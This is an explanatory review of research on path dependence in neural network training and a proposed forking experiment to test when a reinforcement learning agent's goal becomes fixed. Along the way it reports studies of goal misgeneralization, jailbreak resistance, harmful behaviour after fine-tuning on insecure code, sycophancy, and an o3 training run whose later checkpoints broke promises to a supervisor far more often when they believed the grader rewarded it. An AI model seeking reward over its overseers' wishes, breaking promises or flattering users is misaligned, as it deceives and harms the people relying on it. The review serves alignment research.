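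Some checkpoints did differ fairly consistently across the tests, and this affected later training. Wen and colleagues chose a high-scoring checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens and a low-scoring one at 4.9 trillion. After identical further training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one 29.8%. After general training that included some safety examples, the earlier one resisted 53% of attacks that put the start of a harmful answer into the model's reply, and the later one 21%. These two checkpoints were chosen for their extreme scores, but the earlier one also did better than the other checkpoints sampled nearby.

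### When the order of the same data matters

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, ran a fork that separates order from content. They made six copies of a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, after it had trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or examples of unsafe answers with critiques. They then trained all six in the same two stages, first on example answers to instructions and then to prefer the better of two answers.

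After the first stage, the copies scored within about one percentage point of one another on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. The second stage, which contained no special safety material, made all the copies refuse less often. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points for the web-text copy and by 24.0 points for the safety-text copy. The other four kinds of text gave little or no protection against this drop. Similar scores on a diagnostic set therefore don't prove that copies have reached the same solution, because they can still respond differently to more training.

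To isolate the effect of order, Lu and colleagues gave two more copies the same web text and safety text in opposite orders. The safety text protected refusals only when it came last. This is direct evidence of path dependence, since both copies had seen the same material. But the text came in two solid blocks, which a random shuffle would never produce. The effect also nearly disappeared when the last block was a tiny fraction of the earlier training, as in the fork at about 4 trillion tokens. These results do not show that an ordinary change in data order would matter.

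### Errors that set in early

Other behaviours settle early and persist. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), Manna, Snyder and Tabor trained a language model with the design of Meta's OPT on 100 million words and tested it on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. Each test item pairs a grammatical sentence, such as "Patrick is irritating to talk to", with an ungrammatical one, such as "Patrick is about to talk to". The model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

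The model's average preference was correct from early on for 34 kinds of contrast, wrong at first but correct later for nine, and wrong both early and late for 24. It never went from correct to wrong. The preferences mostly formed within the first 5,000 to 7,000 of about 30,800 steps.

Manna and colleagues suggest that the wrong preferences come from the frequencies of word pairs, which a network learns before relationships between distant words. After "is", "about" is 649 times as common as "irritating", which could outweigh the second sentence being incomplete. They think the model then becomes organized around these misleading statistics, and later training corrects the error only slowly. They judged by inspection that 14 of the 24 contrasts were suitable for testing this idea, and 12 of those fitted it.

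There are probably fewer than 24 genuine errors. In five cases the two sets of sentences barely differed in probability, and in five others the test sentences were odd or poorly matched. One of those ten contrasts was also correct by the end. The method also sums a measure of improbability over all the sentences in a set, so a few very improbable sentences can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

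Even the genuine errors show persistence, but not necessarily commitment. If the frequencies of word pairs cause them, every run on the same text should make the same mistakes, whatever its random seed. The two-layer networks that always learn a straight line instead of a V are a similar case. Manna and colleagues followed only one run, so their data can't show which errors would recur with a different seed.

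### What stays the same across seeds

Many features of pretraining recur. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. They usually learned to copy text first and to do multi-step arithmetic much later. The similarity disappeared when the researchers measured each task against the model's own best score. The study measured when models could do a task, and two models could learn tasks in the same order while using different strategies.

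*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten pretraining runs, differing only in seed, for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average scores on standard tests were similar across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, whose loss had spiked during training.

The models agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

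$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On questions with four equally popular options, $p_e$ is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means the models agree on 62.5% of questions.

On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The early peak probably occurs because models at first rely mostly on word frequency, which hardly differs between runs.

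Each model's agreement with its own final answers, by contrast, kept rising until the end of training. So individual answers were still changing late in the run, and models with different seeds did not become more alike as their answers settled. Since these runs never share a checkpoint after step 0, the data can't show when chance stopped affecting the answers. The models are also small, and many of their disagreements may be on questions where the options were nearly tied.

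### Whether longer pretraining makes fine-tuning more predictable

The 2023 AI Alignment Forum post *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* proposed that the length of pretraining determines how much chance affects fine-tuning. It conjectures that a model trained almost to convergence lies deep in one basin, where a single set of features is clearly the most useful for a new task, so all fine-tuning runs would adopt those features and generalize alike. Runs that start from a model far from convergence could adopt different features and generalize differently.

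As part of its evidence, the post notes that fine-tuned copies of BERT split into two clusters, while those of RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer, showed no clear split. It also cites a study in which fine-tuning later RoBERTa checkpoints was more likely to produce linearly connected models, but notes that the study trained only one pair of models for each experiment. The large language models of the time had trained for about one pass through their data, so the post predicted that different fine-tuning runs of these models would generalize differently. It also predicted that smaller models trained on more text, such as LLaMA, would give more consistent results than GPT-3.

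Kwok and colleagues later tested checkpoints of MultiBERT, a reproduction of BERT, taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. They fine-tuned pairs of copies of each checkpoint on five language tasks, slightly perturbing one copy in each pair. On two of the tasks, which involve judging whether one text follows from or answers another, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the highest barriers between copies. When they fine-tuned OLMo checkpoints on school mathematics problems, longer pretraining again sometimes made the outcome less stable. In their image classifiers, by contrast, later checkpoints were more stable.

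These results count against the conjecture as a general rule about basins. The final MultiBERT checkpoint had seen its data about 100 times, so it was not undertrained. Kwok and colleagues speculate that it had fitted the pretraining data so closely that it became brittle. On the tasks where it was least stable, it had lower loss but also lower accuracy than the earlier checkpoints.

These results do not refute the conjecture about generalization, because the experiment measured barriers and did not compare the siblings' answers on a diagnostic set. A push also differs from a new data order. A direct test would fine-tune many copies of each MultiBERT checkpoint with different seeds and compare the spread of their scores on a diagnostic set like HANS.

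Wen and colleagues fine-tuned many OLMo3 checkpoints on code with security flaws, training that can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely. The direction of the effect changed repeatedly over pretraining, which is another reason to doubt a steady trend.

The pretraining run affects at least one kind of behaviour, which harmful requests a safety-trained model refuses, much more than the seed used afterwards does. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that refusal patterns had a correlation of 0.984 between copies of one pretraining run, but 0.811 between runs with different pretraining seeds.

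### Forks in the middle of pretraining

A few researchers have forked pretraining without changing the kind of data. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small models to predict text one character at a time. They forked the training runs at four points, trained the copies on the remaining text in different orders, and compared the final predictions of copies from the same fork.

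Their measure of disagreement, the spread, is the amount by which combining several models' predictions lowers the loss, compared with the average loss of the separate models. It is zero if the models all make the same predictions. Let $R$ be the spread among siblings divided by the spread among fully independent runs. When predictions are close together, the spread behaves approximately like a variance. In that case $R$ is the share of the run-to-run variance that is still open at the fork, and $1-R$ estimates the commitment fraction for the models' predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted the formula

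$$1 - R \approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

where $b/T$ is the fraction of training completed before the fork. The table gives its values at their four fork points.

| Training completed before the fork | Share of the disagreement already settled |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 17% |
| 12.5% | 34% |
| 62.5% | 70% |

The formula must fail near the end of training because it gives 86% there, while copies made at the last step are identical. Over the tested range, predictions became fixed gradually. Early training had a disproportionately large influence, but 30% of the disagreement remained after more than 60% of training. By comparison, ResNet-20 is stable to SGD noise after 3% of training.

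The basin of a language model may also become fixed early, although the evidence is limited. In *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), Speck and Shepard trained pairs of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models. The two runs in a pair differed only at step 200 of 9,536, where one of the 256 pieces of text in the batch was changed to insert a short passage. Fifty steps later, the models trained on the passage predicted it measurably better, but by the end of training there was no detectable difference. The final weights of a pair were 44% as far apart as those of models with different seeds, but the barrier between them was only 3% as high. Changing one piece of text about 2% of the way through training therefore moved the model a long way within what seems to be a single basin. A fork with a new data order would change every later batch, so it could still lead to a different basin.

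Neither of these studies gave the siblings a diagnostic test, and no published study seems to have forked language model pretraining, changed only the data order, and then measured generalization. The curve for ordinary predictions is a poor substitute, because a model's average predictions could be almost settled while its strategy on a particular kind of problem can still change. In OLMo3, the strategy on the answer+1 test reversed twice within 40 billion tokens while the training loss looked stable.

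## Whether goals become fixed, and how a fork could test it

There is even less evidence on goals than on generalization in pretraining. No one seems to have forked a reinforcement learning run at several points, varied only the noise, and compared the goals of the finished copies. In reinforcement learning, a network (the agent) acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Several goals can earn the same reward in training, so chance could in principle decide which one the agent learns.

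### Goals in testable terms

A diagnostic set for goals consists of situations in which two objectives that agree in training require different behavior, such as CoinRun levels with the coin away from the right-hand end. The experimenter counts how often the agent satisfies each objective. The share of test episodes in which it satisfies the first objective is a number that describes the finished network, so the experimenter can calculate a commitment fraction for it.

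This definition concerns only behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise treats motivations as a model of an AI's inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions. It does not claim that some part of the network holds a motivation.

The agent also has to act competently in the test, because an agent that just gets stuck reveals no goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* formalizes this condition by comparing how well an agent's path is explained by a range of agents that each pursue some reward and by a range of policies that don't optimize anything. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to where the target had been during training had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a policy that got stuck when its starting position changed had a probability of 0.07. The calculation becomes impractical in larger worlds,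 where experimenters usually just check that the agent still plays well.

Different parts of one agent can reflect different goals. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. When the same researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, but the actor kept moving the agent right and through the wall in all 114 cases. A test therefore has to specify which output it measures. For most purposes that should be the actor's, since the actor determines what the agent does.

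A goal may also be a set of graded preferences instead of a single target. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then tested them in mazes with two objects, mostly objects they had not been trained to reach. It gave each object a score for each agent, fitted to the agent's choices in three quarters of the pairs. For 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents' preferences between unfamiliar objects were mostly consistent, although nothing in training required them to be.

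### What path dependence predicts

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, have worked out what we should see if goals are strongly path dependent. Finished models would fall into distinct clusters, and each run would enter its cluster early and stay there. After a small nudge to the weights, further training would return the network to the middle of its cluster. A strong enough nudge would move it to another cluster for the rest of training. Few nudges would have an intermediate effect.

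Inspecting a model partway through training would also let us predict the finished model's goal. If half of all runs produce an agent with the wrong goal, inspecting a run midway should show whether it will be one of them.

If path dependence is low, late circuits (groups of weights that together perform some function) overwrite early ones. For example, a general-purpose circuit might form late and replace many narrower ones because it handles more cases with fewer weights. A safety property that depended on the old circuits would look stable at every check until it suddenly disappeared. In the extreme case, every run arrives at the same circuits regardless of the order in which the network learns things.

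The researchers who set out these predictions did not say which picture is right. They guessed that the signs of path dependence tend to occur together, but they had no proof, and at least two of the signs don't always do so. In the PolyPythias runs described earlier, each model's answers grew steadily closer to its own final answers, while models with different seeds became no more alike.

### Disagreements about what counts

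Sceptics replied that separate training runs of current architectures usually give very similar results, and that this is already strong evidence against path dependence. One response was that a simple intervention can still change the outcome even when nearly all seeds agree. Suppose only one random start in $10^{15}$ leads to a different solution. Selecting that solution takes about 50 bits of information, since $\log_2 10^{15} \approx 50$, and a deliberate change to the training recipe can easily supply 50 bits.

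The example was a two-layer network with 500 neurons per layer, trained on toy data. If the first 100 or so training steps include a penalty that pushes weights toward zero, the network learns a different boundary between the classes. That boundary lasts for at least 5,000 more steps after the penalty is removed.

The sceptic accepted that such interventions probably work but would not call this path dependence, because the path makes almost no difference under ordinary training. Both positions are reasonable, and they call for different experiments. A fork that varies only the noise tests for path dependence in the sceptic's sense. If every child run ends up with the same goal, the experimenter still has to try an intervention to learn whether the goal could have been different.

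Others doubted that there is one answer for all of machine learning, since some training processes are probably much more path dependent than others. They also pointed out that path dependence is easier to show than to rule out. Two runs that behave differently are enough to show it, but ruling it out requires showing that the models are equivalent on nearly every input. So siblings that agree on a goal test may still disagree on a test that nobody has tried.

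### Whether goals are fixed along with the basin

Some of the earlier results suggest that siblings in the same basin will tend to have the same goal. Fine-tuned copies of BERT in different clusters tended to use different shortcuts. Image classifiers that stayed linearly connected to their parent usually kept relying on the same cue. If a goal depends on which features a network uses, much of the goal could become fixed when the basin does.

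Reinforcement learning also has a mechanism of its own that could fix a goal early. Suppose an agent can pursue goal A, pursue goal B, or fail. Either goal earns a reward of 1 in training, and failure earns 0. The agent has an adjustable score $\theta$ for each option and chooses options with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities of the two goals, so that the average reward is $J = a + b$. If training follows the gradient of $J$, the scores change according to

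$$\frac{d\theta_A}{dt} = a(1-J), \qquad \frac{d\theta_B}{dt} = b(1-J)$$

The score for the more common goal rises faster, and both scores stop changing once the agent always succeeds. Dividing one equation by the other shows that $e^{-\theta_B} - e^{-\theta_A}$ stays constant, which is enough to calculate how often the agent ends up pursuing each goal. If it starts out pursuing A 2% of the time and B 1%, then once it succeeds 99% of the time, it pursues A 97% of the time and B 2%. A lead that arises by chance near the end of training hardly grows, because $1-J$ is then close to zero.

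This model has no noise, and its options share no weights, so it only illustrates how an early lead could become permanent. The starting point matters for the same reason. The post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, also describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics that depend on the checkpoint where reinforcement learning begins.

Fixing the basin may not fix the goal. A language model goes through a long pretraining before reinforcement learning starts, so its basin could be settled before it has received any reward. The training loss also may not distinguish between goals. If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, there need not be a barrier between them, as in the earlier example of two linear models that rely on different inputs.

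The third reason is that an agent's behaviour determines its own training data. Two agents that act differently visit different places or write different answers, and then learn from those, whereas two image classifiers forked from one checkpoint see the same pictures in different orders. If the first few successful answers in one run happen to begin with a summary, training will reinforce summaries along with correctness, and later answers will contain more summaries. Siblings could therefore move apart even if they began in a region where supervised training would have kept them together.

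For a small agent that learns everything in one run, the basin and the goal plausibly settle at about the same time. The argument is much weaker for language models, because OLMo3's susceptibility to harmful fine-tuning kept changing direction late in pretraining.

### Goals across random seeds

The first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization suggested that chance matters little. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that behaviour in each experiment was consistent across several training seeds. In one experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, so they seemed to prefer colour to shape.

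In a much larger experiment, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. They concluded instead that the agents had learned to detect the target through one of the image's colour channels, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining with only a different random seed could change an agent's preferences, and a few seeds produced agents that behaved unlike all the others.

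These results are compatible if seeds matter most when the candidate goals are about equally easy to learn. In CoinRun, running to the right is probably much easier to learn than recognizing a coin, so every run may learn it. Two colour channels are nearly interchangeable, so chance has more influence on which one a run learns to use.

Small changes to the training levels can also have a large effect. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. So a goal can be the same for every seed yet easy to change through the data, as the response to the sceptics suggested.

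### Goals learned one after another

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment closer to a fork. The experimenters trained an agent on each of 12 objects, made copies, and trained each copy to pursue one of eight objects in a second stage. Features of the first object kept some of their value to the agent after the second stage, even if the second object lacked them.

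The paper explains this with a simple model. An agent gives each feature a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object is worth some fixed amount $v$. In the simplest case, where the agent learns all features equally easily and starts with values of zero, each of the object's features ends up with an equal share of $v$.

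Suppose the agent first learns to reach a red cross. Red and cross each get a value of $v/2$. In the second stage, the target is a black cross, which is already worth $v/2$ because of its shape. Training only has to add the remaining $v/2$, so black and cross gain $v/4$ each. The agent now values red at $v/2$ and black at $v/4$, so it would choose a red ring over a black one, although its most recent target was black. If the stages had come in the opposite order, it would choose the black one.

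The trained agents showed strong order effects when two targets shared a feature, but across all the agents, a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted preferences almost as well as one that included it. The results show that an early goal can persist through later training. Because the experimenters used only one random seed for each sequence of targets, we can't tell from them whether a copy trained with different noise would have kept that goal.

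### One run of o3

The most direct evidence that a goal can change during the training of a large model comes from a run that trained the capabilities of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without any safety training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined checkpoints from this run to find out whether the model was doing what its users and developers wanted or what it believed its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward. The two usually agree in training, so the model's ordinary behaviour doesn't show which one it is following.

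Their method makes them disagree.

1. Make two copies of a checkpoint.
2. Train one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which state that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
3. Train the other copy on documents that state the opposite.
4. Give both copies a task that they can complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor, and compare how often they break it.

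Specifying both preferences is important because in early trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
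|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 coding tests with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its preferences between other parties, such as users and the law, changed comparatively little.

The increase may not occur in every model. In a replication with OLMo3, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such increase between checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models were trained differently, so this doesn't contradict the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers isn't enough by itself to produce the increase.

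Højmark and colleagues copied checkpoints, but their experiment can't show when a goal became fixed, because the two copies differ in their beliefs rather than in training noise, and neither continues the original run. If OpenAI had forked the early checkpoint, all of the child runs might have come to side with the grader by the end, or only some of them. If all of them had, the outcome would not have depended on chance, even though it was not yet visible at the early checkpoint.

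### How traits spread

Later work tries to explain why such traits become more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection.

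The idea can be stated in one line. Let $z$ be 1 for an answer that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and let $w$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

where bars denote averages over the model's answers before the step. If half the answers have the trait and a step makes them 2% more likely relative to the rest, the share rises from 50% to about 50.5%.

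A trait can become more common during training without being rewarded itself. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* rewarded only the quality of an answer. Traits that correlated positively with quality became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking could spread in a similar way. In that model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, and enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability.

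If a trait correlates strongly with reward, most siblings will probably acquire it wherever the experimenter forks the run. If it has almost no correlation with reward, its share can drift, and the answers each run happens to sample could decide the outcome. The equation describes how the average changes from one step to the next, so it can help identify traits worth testing. To find when a run becomes committed to a trait, the experimenter also needs to know the spread between runs, which depends on how noise builds up or fades over the rest of training.

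### Sycophancy from pretraining to release

Sycophancy is the tendency to give in to a user's opinion without new evidence. It is not quite a goal, but researchers have followed it through training in unusual detail. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints (504 of them from pretraining) from 30 training histories. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story and a verdict it had supposedly already given, then had the user disagree or express an opinion.

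How much a model gave in to an opposing opinion developed separately from which questions it gave in on. In most of the training histories, models already gave in before post-training (the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant). In OLMo3's 7-billion-parameter model, the effect of an opposing opinion more than doubled within 2,000 steps when training began to include data containing instructions. But the pattern of which questions the final model gave in on most usually emerged only in post-training.

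To measure this, Huang and Cai predicted a released model's pattern from earlier checkpoints, after accounting for answers that change even without pressure. For Tülu-3, an 8-billion-parameter model, using the checkpoint from its own preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error. Using a sibling that had gone through different post-training from the same base model removed only 19%. Models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning were an exception, since the base often predicted their patterns much better.

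Two models with the same pretraining can be sycophantic in different places, which is further evidence against assuming that pretraining determines all behaviour. The comparison can't isolate the effect of chance, because the siblings had different data and training methods. A sibling trained with the same data and methods but a new seed might have matched the final model's pattern almost exactly. The preference-training checkpoint also scores high partly because it comes so close to the end of training.

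### A fork at the start of reinforcement learning

One small project varied almost nothing but chance. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained 60 copies of a 2-billion-parameter chat model for 600 steps on the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model scored itself from 0 to 9, and that score was the reward. Half the copies received one wording of the request for a score, and half received another.

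Even copies with the same wording ended up very different. Some claimed to have feelings, one kind behaved like a party loyalist, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. The copies began with identical weights, so the starting model had not fixed which persona would emerge.

Zhong describes this as a toy project, and it is an extreme case because nothing outside the model constrained the reward. Training reinforces a persona that rates itself highly, whatever it says. With an external grader, fewer personas would earn a high reward, so the copies might well agree more. Zhong tested each run every 50 steps but did not fork any of them again partway through, so the results show that the outcome was not yet fixed at step 0, but not when it became fixed.

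### Designing the missing experiment

A simple maze or platform game is the best place to start, because the experimenter can control which objectives agree in training and test the agent's goal with little compute. The goal must also vary by chance between runs, so a pilot should train perhaps 20 agents from different seeds and check that their goals differ. The colour-channel maze is a promising candidate. The main experiment would then go as follows.

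1. Train five parents to the end from different random initial weights, and save checkpoints at 2%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of training.
2. Make eight children from each checkpoint, and train them to the end with new noise.
3. Test every finished agent in levels where the candidate goals disagree.
4. For each fork point, compare the variation among siblings with the variation between families.

Each checkpoint has to include the optimizer's state, the weights of the actor and the critic, any running statistics used to rescale observations or rewards, and the state of the game. For a language model, the checkpoint may also need to include the reference model that keeps its answers from changing too much.

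The children should then get new seeds for the levels they see, the actions they sample and the order of their batches. A smaller set of children could keep the same levels and vary only the sampled actions, much as Zhong kept the prompts the same. Comparing the two sets would show how much of the divergence comes from the sampled actions.

For the main result, the children should continue the parent's learning-rate schedule, since the question is when ordinary training fixes the goal. Restarting the schedule at one fork point, as Frankle and colleagues did for image classifiers, would show whether the goal seems fixed at late checkpoints only because the learning rate has fallen. At the 50% point, two restarted children for each parent would add ten full runs. If the agent explores less as training goes on, the experimenter should restart the exploration schedule too.

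The goal test needs many episodes, because measurement error makes siblings look more different than they are and would make commitment seem to come later. If an agent chooses each goal half the time, its measured preference has a standard error of five percentage points over 100 episodes and 1.6 points over 1,000. The experimenter should also record each agent's score on ordinary levels, to distinguish a different goal from poor play.

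Two more measurements would connect the result to other research on forks. Testing the parents' goals at each fork point would show whether an agent's current goal predicts its children's final goals. Measuring the barrier between siblings would show whether the basin and the goal become fixed together. The barrier here is the reward lost along the line between the siblings' weights. If siblings had different goals but no barrier between them, that would be direct evidence that the basin and the goal don't become fixed together.

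The experimenter could test the prediction about nudges by briefly training two extra children per checkpoint on levels that reward only one of the goals, then returning them to ordinary levels. This would add about 34 full runs. The test would be especially useful at fork points where the ordinary children all learn the same goal, because it could show whether a goal that chance no longer affects is still easy to change.

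### What eight children can show

Eight children give only a rough estimate of how fixed a parent's outcome is. If each child had a 69% chance of acquiring some goal, all eight would still acquire it about 5% of the time. Eight children with the same goal therefore rule out even odds, but not a substantial chance of a different outcome.

The small number of parents is a bigger weakness, because the commitment fraction depends on differences between families. Suppose the true fraction is 0.5 and the goal scores follow a normal distribution. With five parents and eight children each, 95% of the estimates would fall between about 0.01 and 0.78. With 20 parents and two children each, the range would be about 0.09 to 0.76. The first design is better for studying individual checkpoints, and the second for estimating the average across training runs. Both could reveal a jump from nearly 0 to nearly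 1 but couldn't reliably tell 0.4 from 0.6.

### What it would cost

A child forked at a fraction $f$ of training needs only $1-f$ of a full run. With $P$ parents and $m$ children at each fork point, the total number of full runs is

$$N = P\Big(1 + m\sum_f (1-f)\Big)$$

For five parents and eight children, this gives

$$5\,(1 + 8\times 3.38) \approx 140$$

The version with 20 parents and two children would take about 155.

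The compute needed for 140 runs depends on the task. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent for 200 million time steps, so the full design would need about 28 billion. The maze agents with two successive goals needed only 3 million steps per stage, so 140 runs of a single stage would take 420 million steps, about as many as two CoinRun runs. The compute per step differs between the tasks, but a small research group should be able to run the maze version.

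Testing the fork points in stages would save more compute. Because the commitment fraction can't fall during training, an experimenter could start with the 25% point alone, which takes 35 full runs including the parents. If the goal already seems fixed there, the next fork should be at 10%, which would take another 36 runs. If it still seems open, a fork at 50% would take only 20 more. Because each estimate is uncertain, the experimenter would need more families to resolve a borderline result before choosing an earlier or later fork.

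Researchers could also estimate a lower bound on the commitment fraction without forking. They would test the goal of many independent runs partway through training, use some of the runs to fit a prediction of the final goal from the test result, and measure how much of the variance in final goals it explains in the other runs. That share is a lower bound because no prediction from a checkpoint can do better than the average outcome of all its possible children. Zhong's 60 runs, tested every 50 steps, would already allow a rough version of this for personas. The bound could be far too low if the weights already determine the outcome in a way the test can't yet detect.

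Another shortcut would be to predict the end of training instead of running it. According to *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), the main change that reinforcement learning makes to a language model's weights grows almost linearly. Extrapolating from early training made the process up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping over 96% of the reasoning performance. But extrapolation is a poor substitute for a fork, because it assumes that training will continue in its early direction, and a goal that changes late might depend on the small differences it leaves out.

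For language models, the most practical version would start from an existing pretrained model and fork only its reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues' method could serve as the goal test, but the full design produces 200 finished children, and testing each would mean training at least two copies of it on opposing documents. A first experiment could use a small open model, two fork points and a behavioural test that needs less compute, then use document training only on siblings whose behaviour already seems to differ.
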